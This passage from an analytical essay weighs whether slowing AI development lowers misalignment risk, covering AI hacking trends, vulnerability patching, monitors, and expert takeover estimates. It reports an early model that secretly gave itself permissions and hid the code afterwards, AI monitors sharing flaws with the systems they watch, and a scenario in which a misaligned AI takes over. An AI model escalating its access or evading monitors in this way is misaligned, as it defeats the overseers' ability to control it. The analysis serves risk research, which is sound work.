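She applies the idea to misuse and is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from machines more capable than themselves. Part of the idea still applies to near-human misaligned AI, because open-weight copies that pursue their own aims are dangerous for much the same reasons as copies that obey criminals, and neither can become common until the ability has spread. However, the buffer does not protect against the newest model inside the company that built it. Only preparations made before that model existed can help. An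 unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so defenders there did not have months between the ability's first appearance and its first harmful use.

### How attack and defence change as both grow

Attackers and defenders can both use better AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who gains when both sides increase their efforts by the same proportion. In their model of hacking, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

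S = A(N − D)/N.

For a system with 100 flaws, the result is:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and the defender later, because the defender eventually finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker little to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in land invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border. They also show that defenders gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is plausible if both use similar AI tools.

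The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, since its own interceptors would get in each other's way. With one interceptor per missile and an 80% success rate, about two missiles would get through in an attack of ten, and about twenty in an attack of a hundred.

Their hacking model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has closed it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Suppose that only a share f of systems has installed each fix. The attacker can then use an average of

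A(1 − fD/N)

flaws on each system. When both sides have found all 100 flaws, this leaves 20 if f is 80% and 50 if f is 50%. If f is below one-half, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides' tools improve, and the later stage that favours the defender never arrives. How quickly people install fixes may therefore matter as much as how well AI finds flaws.

### How fast AI hacking has improved

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks about 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The length grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

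Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited how much text models could process in each task, so the results understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

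Attacking a real bank would be harder than succeeding in these tests. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the full attack on one of AISI's two simulated company networks in six of ten attempts, and on the other in three of ten. But the model began with access to the network, and no security staff tried to stop it. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would translate to defended systems.

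### What defenders did with early access

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Such schemes use the adaptation buffer as Toner recommends, by giving defenders a new ability while attackers still lack it.

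According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which uses a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to these companies repairing their own code.

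Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many companies use. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's public count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives a later one for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
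|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws reported by Anthropic that had a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

Critics think the results are worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. The larger number seems the better measure of how much software has a patch. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found in their own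 products and fixed quietly, so the public counts probably understate what defenders have achieved. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, which gives it some reason to judge the results harshly.

Some reports in the backlog are false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low in severity. False alarms don't help attackers, but each one takes up a maintainer's time.

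Attackers don't seem to have used many of the real flaws so far. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about flaws that Anthropic hasn't made public or about attackers with better models.

The ledger also partly supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about finding the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, defenders are duplicating one another's work, but an attacker could also find the same flaws during the wait. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic has withheld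 the details needed to check its claims. If he is right, the buffer for finding flaws was already over when Glasswing began, although a buffer for turning them into attacks might remain.

### Months to defend and months to spread

Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones after roughly four to seven months. Defenders' tasks take very different amounts of time:

| Task | Approximate time |
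|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks on average |
| Usual wait before publishing a flaw's details | 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch |
| Building Britain's planned AI-powered national cyber defence | Possibly 5 years |

The first two figures come from Anthropic. The last comes from ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, which mentions a system that GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, is building.

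A rich software company can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the patch well within four months, but a small volunteer project may not be able to. At the pace of patching since May, open-source maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no new reports. That estimate is too high if many of the reports are wrong or if Anthropic has failed to count some patches, but the true figure would have to be about a tenth as large to fit within the four-month buffer.

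A patch also protects users only once they install it. The usual 45-day wait gives them time to do so, but a hospital or power company may need longer because it can't easily switch off a machine for an update. Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, as with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into attacks.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warns that current patching routines weren't built for flaws being found so quickly, and that attackers stand to gain disproportionately (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). Anthropic also expects a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly, followed by a safer one in which developers catch most flaws before release. A long interval would leave more time to reach the safer period, while a short one might fall almost entirely within the dangerous one.

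### Why biology is slower

A software company can copy a patch to a billion computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs clinical trials, and then factories have to make a dose for each person and health workers have to deliver it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers designed one of the first vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months later, and a year after that most people in the poorest countries were still unvaccinated. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have shortened the whole process by only a few days.

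AI may help attackers sooner than defenders. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Carrying out such a plan still takes materials and laboratory skill. But in 2025 Toner already thought people could clearly foresee AI helping novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for this ability had begun.

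Some biological defences don't depend on knowing which pathogen will appear. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, antivirals that work against many viruses, and checks on customers who order DNA. These are more promising than preparing a vaccine for every possible threat. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their condition that defenders can cover every weak point seems unachievable if each pathogen needs its own vaccine. A good mask works against many pathogens, and people can make masks before the danger arrives, while the slowest steps in making a new vaccine begin only after someone has identified the disease.

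### When a longer interval helps

Extra time helps most when defence takes a fixed number of months and the spread of AI takes longer if progress slows. Suppose that at full speed the interval lasts two years and dangerous open-weight models appear after six months. At half speed, both take twice as long. Countermeasures take 18 months from the start of the interval at any speed. Once the models are available, the hazard rate from them is 5% a year without countermeasures and 0.5% with them:

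| Speed of AI progress | Length of interval | Risk if defenders prepare | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 years | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Half | 4 years | 3.7% | 14% |
| Quarter | 8 years | 3.0% | 26% |
| Eighth | 16 years | 5.8% | 45% |

If defenders prepare, slowing AI development to a quarter of full speed lowers the risk, because countermeasures are ready before the dangerous models spread. Slowing it further raises the risk again, because the defences are imperfect and must hold for longer. If defenders do nothing, every extra year adds risk at the full rate.

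Delaying open releases would directly lengthen the buffer for an existing ability, even if the leading developers didn't slow down. If only the leaders paused, their followers would keep catching up, so the buffer wouldn't grow.

Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why defenders might not use the extra time. Governments, companies and the public may not share an understanding of the danger, institutions may lack the money or skill to respond, and countries may fail to coordinate. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects, and harm from AI may be harder to trace to its cause than harm from cigarettes. A long interval would help a society that learns slowly but eventually acts, but not one that stops preparing whenever a few years pass without a disaster.

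### Attacks that need only one success

The risk from independent attacks accumulates in the same way as the risk from independent model generations. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once in 100 attempts. If it stops 99.9%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%. If attempts become ten times as common, defenders must cut the share that succeed to a tenth to keep the risk from rising. Cheap AI labour could increase the number of attempts by much more than tenfold.

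An attack with many steps gives defenders more chances to stop it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step of a 32-step attack on a network, the attacker completes the whole attack about 19% of the time. At 10% per step, this falls to about 3%. This is one reason to expect that AISI's tests on undefended networks overstate the danger from today's models.

A successful break-in also doesn't have to cause a catastrophe. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, which would limit the harm if other defences failed. Such measures work less well against a contagious disease, because an outbreak from a single release can keep growing after the attacker has stopped.

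### When the defender is misaligned too

AI defenders can improve as quickly as AI attackers, which is one of the benefits of Carlsmith's safety loop. But they may share the attackers' faults. Suppose a monitoring AI normally stops 95% of dangerous actions, but has a 10% chance of sharing a hidden flaw with the systems it watches, in which case it stops none. On average, 14.5% of dangerous actions get through. Improving the normal rate to 99% lowers this only to 10.9%, and no improvement in skill can bring it below 10%. A monitor from a different developer might help more than a more skilled one from the same developer.

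Bernardi and colleagues expect people to rely on AI auditors as AI systems' work becomes too difficult for people to check alone. The auditors also need access to the networks and code they protect, which adds to exposure. IT Brew describes an incident from Mythos Preview's system card in which an early version inserted code to give itself permissions it didn't have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview to defenders of some of the world's most important software. A misaligned defender would be unusually well placed to sabotage that work, though the early incident doesn't mean that the later version did so.

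Some defences need much less trust in AI. A company can require a second proof of identity at login, keep complete records of activity on its network and give each program only the access it needs. An engineer can test whether a patch closes a flaw, whichever system wrote it, although a hidden weakness elsewhere in the patch would be harder to find. Judging whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own aims is harder still, and an AI monitor given this job may fail without any obvious sign.

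## Expert estimates of risk with and without a slowdown

No one has measured S or q, so any position on slowing AI has to rely on judgement. Several people have published estimates, but their definitions of a slowdown range from a month's delay at one company to a decade-long treaty.

### Estimates for different plans

The most detailed estimates accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs AI Futures Project, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had compared similar plans in 2025. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", an international slowdown that each country can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as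 opposed to just a single year".

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated what would happen if people attempted each of several plans from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports his chances of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which the table below turns into chances of a takeover:

| Plan | What slows AI down | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of takeover |
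|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international deal | About 6 years | 28% |
| B | US sabotage of Chinese projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+ | Regulation within the US | 1.5 years | 55% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% |
| D | Almost nothing | 1 year | 75% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The period he measures differs slightly from the interval discussed here, because an AI might be able to take over before it is superintelligent.

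In the table, plans with longer intervals have lower estimated risk, but the plans differ in much more than length. Lifland expects Plan A to produce a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D only 200. Plan C lasts about a month longer than Plan D, yet its estimated risk is 15 percentage points lower. An extra month could hardly reduce risk that much by itself, so most of the difference must come from how the leading company uses its time and computers. If a shortage of chips stretched Plan D to six years and developers took no more care, these estimates would give little reason to expect its risk to fall to Plan A's 28%.

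Risk estimates for the faster plans differ widely. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D, while Kokotajlo puts it at roughly 70% and 90%. Under Plan A, the individual estimates all fall between 19% and 30%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk by 15 to 26 points for Greenblatt and by 60 to 71 points for Kokotajlo.

Greenblatt's figures for Plans A and C are close, but they come from different parts of the project and rest on different assumptions, so they are weak evidence that a treaty would add almost nothing to the safety of a careful leading company. Even for Plan C alone, Lifland gives about 50% in one place and 60% in another. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even under Plan A. This is lower than any of the takeover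 estimates for that plan, perhaps because some takeovers would leave people alive.

Plan A addresses exposure and proliferation but doesn't try to minimise them. In the scenario, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and by 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of all work by economic value. The plan is meant to make this safe by publishing nearly all AI research, tracking the chips and building data centres that people can switch off. For Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends accepting some risk of losing control earlier to gain time before people hand safety work to AI, because this probably minimises total risk.

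A reader questioned the scenario's reliance on controlling chips. If researchers keep publishing their ideas, one of them might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and controlling large data centres would no longer be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that restricting such ideas could help but feared it would also make safety claims harder for outsiders to check. The scenario slows the discovery of new methods without banning discussion of them.

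They also think an indefinite halt might be better than Plan A. Their main worry is that the agreement would collapse within about a decade and a new race would begin with less alignment research done. In their version of the halt, companies move computers from training to running existing models, which roughly doubles the amount of AI use available, so even a complete stop in AI progress could increase exposure.

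### A developer that spends 5% on safety

A forum analysis gives risk estimates for a company that never slows down and spends 5% of its resources on preventing a takeover. The company must first align an AI capable enough for people to hand it all safety work. If the company spends the 5% in the default way, the analysis gives a 25% chance that this AI is secretly scheming. If it isn't, there is a 60% chance that the handover fails for another reason, such as the AI's poor judgement or the safety team never completing it. The chance of failure is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.4, or 70%. If the company spends the 5% ideally, the chance falls to about 25%.

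The aligned AI must then keep its successors aligned while the other 95% of resources go into making them more capable. The analysis gives this an 80% chance of working, for a total risk of 76% by default and 40% in the ideal case. The company spends the same share and takes the same time in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well it chooses its safety work. These are quick guesses, and the person who guessed 60% had come to see it as too pessimistic by the time of a later edit.

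The analysis assumes that scheming by an earlier AI that is merely better than people at programming would not be fatal. Nearly all the danger therefore comes at the handover or afterwards. This assumption is bound to make extra time look attractive, because the years before the handover add almost no risk.

Someone in the same discussion pointed out that slow progress may be a bad sign. If each improvement in AI takes a lot of research, alignment may too, since both depend on similar experiments. An interval that is long because AI is hard to improve could then be less safe than its length suggests. A deliberate slowdown is not evidence that alignment is hard, because the delay comes from a decision.

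### What AI researchers prefer

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, including 5% who chose much slower. Another 27% chose the current rate, and 38% chose a faster one, including 16% who chose much faster.

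Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the objection that less careful developers would catch up does not apply. Respondents could also have preferred faster progress in the hope of new medicines, even if they thought it made misalignment more likely. Their answers are better evidence of how divided the field was in 2023 than of how the length of the interval affects total misalignment risk.

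AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey that covered how fast researchers expected AI to progress, which may differ from how fast they wanted it to progress. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many minds. Researchers' views can move quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. It also warns that such surveys suffer from selection bias and that wording can affect answers.

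### The 2026 debate

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Hamamoto's summary, they asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate pause. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed, wants to avoid an explosion in AI progress by temporarily slowing it to a rate still much faster than today's. Under such a slowdown, the interval between near-human AI and superintelligence could still be short by most people's standards.

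Drake Thomas, another signatory, who works at Anthropic, would use the time to study how models work internally, conduct outside audits, automate alignment research and prepare for pandemics. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, though he says the number changes from day to day. He gives no separate figure for a world that slows down, so his estimate can't be used to measure how much a slowdown would help.

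Samuel Hammond, who defended the letter, does address proliferation. He notes that defenders have little time before open-weight models match Mythos, and proposes "buffers" between jumps in capability so that people can adapt. He would start with an agreement among American companies and leave China until later, which might give Chinese developers time to close the gap.

Geoffrey Irving went further than the letter and argued that nobody at a leading company should be doing research to make AI more capable. He expects that if one company stops, others will find it easier to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders also demanded a pause, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the use of AI to create new viruses. A pause on development would not take the AI in either example out of use.

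Amodei argued in June that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for an extra year or two. His point about slow institutions concerns the benefits of more time, but he also wants AI companies to host outside evaluators, who could look for danger in models the companies are already running.

A delay of a year or two is easier to defend than a delay of a decade. Suppose that the hazard rate is 2% a year and q is 20%. Two more years would lower total risk if they cut q below 16.7%, while ten more years would have to cut it to about 2%. On these invented figures, Amodei's proposal would need only modest progress in alignment to lower total risk. OpenAI's pauses in August and September lasted days or weeks, so even the short delay he proposes would be far longer than anything the industry has tried.

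Some of the proposed slowdowns would put more AI into use, even as the models improved more slowly. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo would use the freed computing power for safety research and useful products. If the other half already served customers and all the freed computing power were added to it, customers would have 80% more computing power for running copies of the models.

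thezvi describes three basic objections to a pause: that coordination can't work, that the lost benefits would be too great, and that AI won't become powerful enough to justify one. He says many opponents expect fairly gradual progress anyway, so they hear a demand to slow it down as a demand for stagnation. thezvi favours preparing to slow down and isn't a neutral source on his opponents' reasons. None of the three objections is that a longer interval raises misalignment risk. The coordination objection comes closest, since a failed agreement could hold back careful companies while others caught up.

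### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes what could happen with and without a slowdown. Kokotajlo calls it a "concrete possible future" on Lawfare's podcast. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027 and finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee then has to decide whether to keep using the model.

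In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own aims, people give that successor more and more control over the economy and the armed forces, and by the end of 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts and then shuts down Agent-4. It brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The government gives it the computers of rival American companies so that it can accept some delay. OpenBrain has aligned superintelligence the following year.

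People survive partly because of the delay, which lasts only months, and partly because OpenBrain removes the misaligned model and reduces the number of competing projects. If OpenBrain had spent those months improving its tests while Agent-4 kept working, the extra time might have given Agent-4 more opportunity to take over.

A successful slowdown and a disastrous race are only two of a vast number of possible stories, so presenting them as the two endings doesn't imply that each has a 50% chance. Adding detail also makes a story less likely, even though it makes the story more convincing. If a story needs ten events and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening.

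The later *AI 2040* uses the slowdown ending to illustrate how Plan C might continue. Although that ending is a happy one, its authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan C run from 20% to 70%, and at least two of them think takeover is more likely than not. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that AI had progressed 70% to 90% as fast as the original scenario predicted. That is a respectable record for the scenario's capability forecasts, but it isn't evidence about which ending is more likely.

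A scenario is more useful for finding gaps in a plan. To write the slowdown ending, the authors had to decide who would stop Agent-4, which models would replace it and how the United States would keep its lead. They wrote *AI 2040* partly to test a plan in this way, because they think many AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. A plan can pass this test and still be unlikely to happen. Five of the authors put Plan A's chances at between 3% and 15%.

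### Why the estimates differ

These judgements are less independent than their number suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both scenarios, and the *AI 2040* team discussed one another's estimates for months. They also belong to a small community that reads the same essays and reacts to the same incidents. People who spend a year writing about AI takeover are probably more worried about it than most of their colleagues. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

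Many people in the debate have money at stake. A slowdown could cost Anthropic revenue, but it could also protect the company from rivals if it slowed them more. Employees who own shares in AI companies and executives who oppose a slowdown have the same mixed incentives. These incentives don't make any of them wrong, but they do make support from an AI company's chief executive weak evidence that a slowdown would be safe.

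Greenblatt and Kokotajlo worked on the same project and used the same definitions, so their disagreement is unusually informative. The 50-point gap between their estimates under Plan C probably comes mostly from different views of how hard alignment is and how much a rushed safety team could achieve. The choice between Plan A and an indefinite halt depends more on politics. Someone who expects a US–China agreement to last for decades has less reason to keep making AI more capable while it holds.

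None of the estimates separates the risk during the slowdown from the risk at the final step to superintelligence. Lifland's 28% for Plan A is consistent with a 20% risk during the slowdown followed by a 10% risk at the final step, or with 10% followed by 20%. In the first case, there would be more reason to shorten the slowdown or run fewer AI systems during it, and in the second, more reason to extend it.
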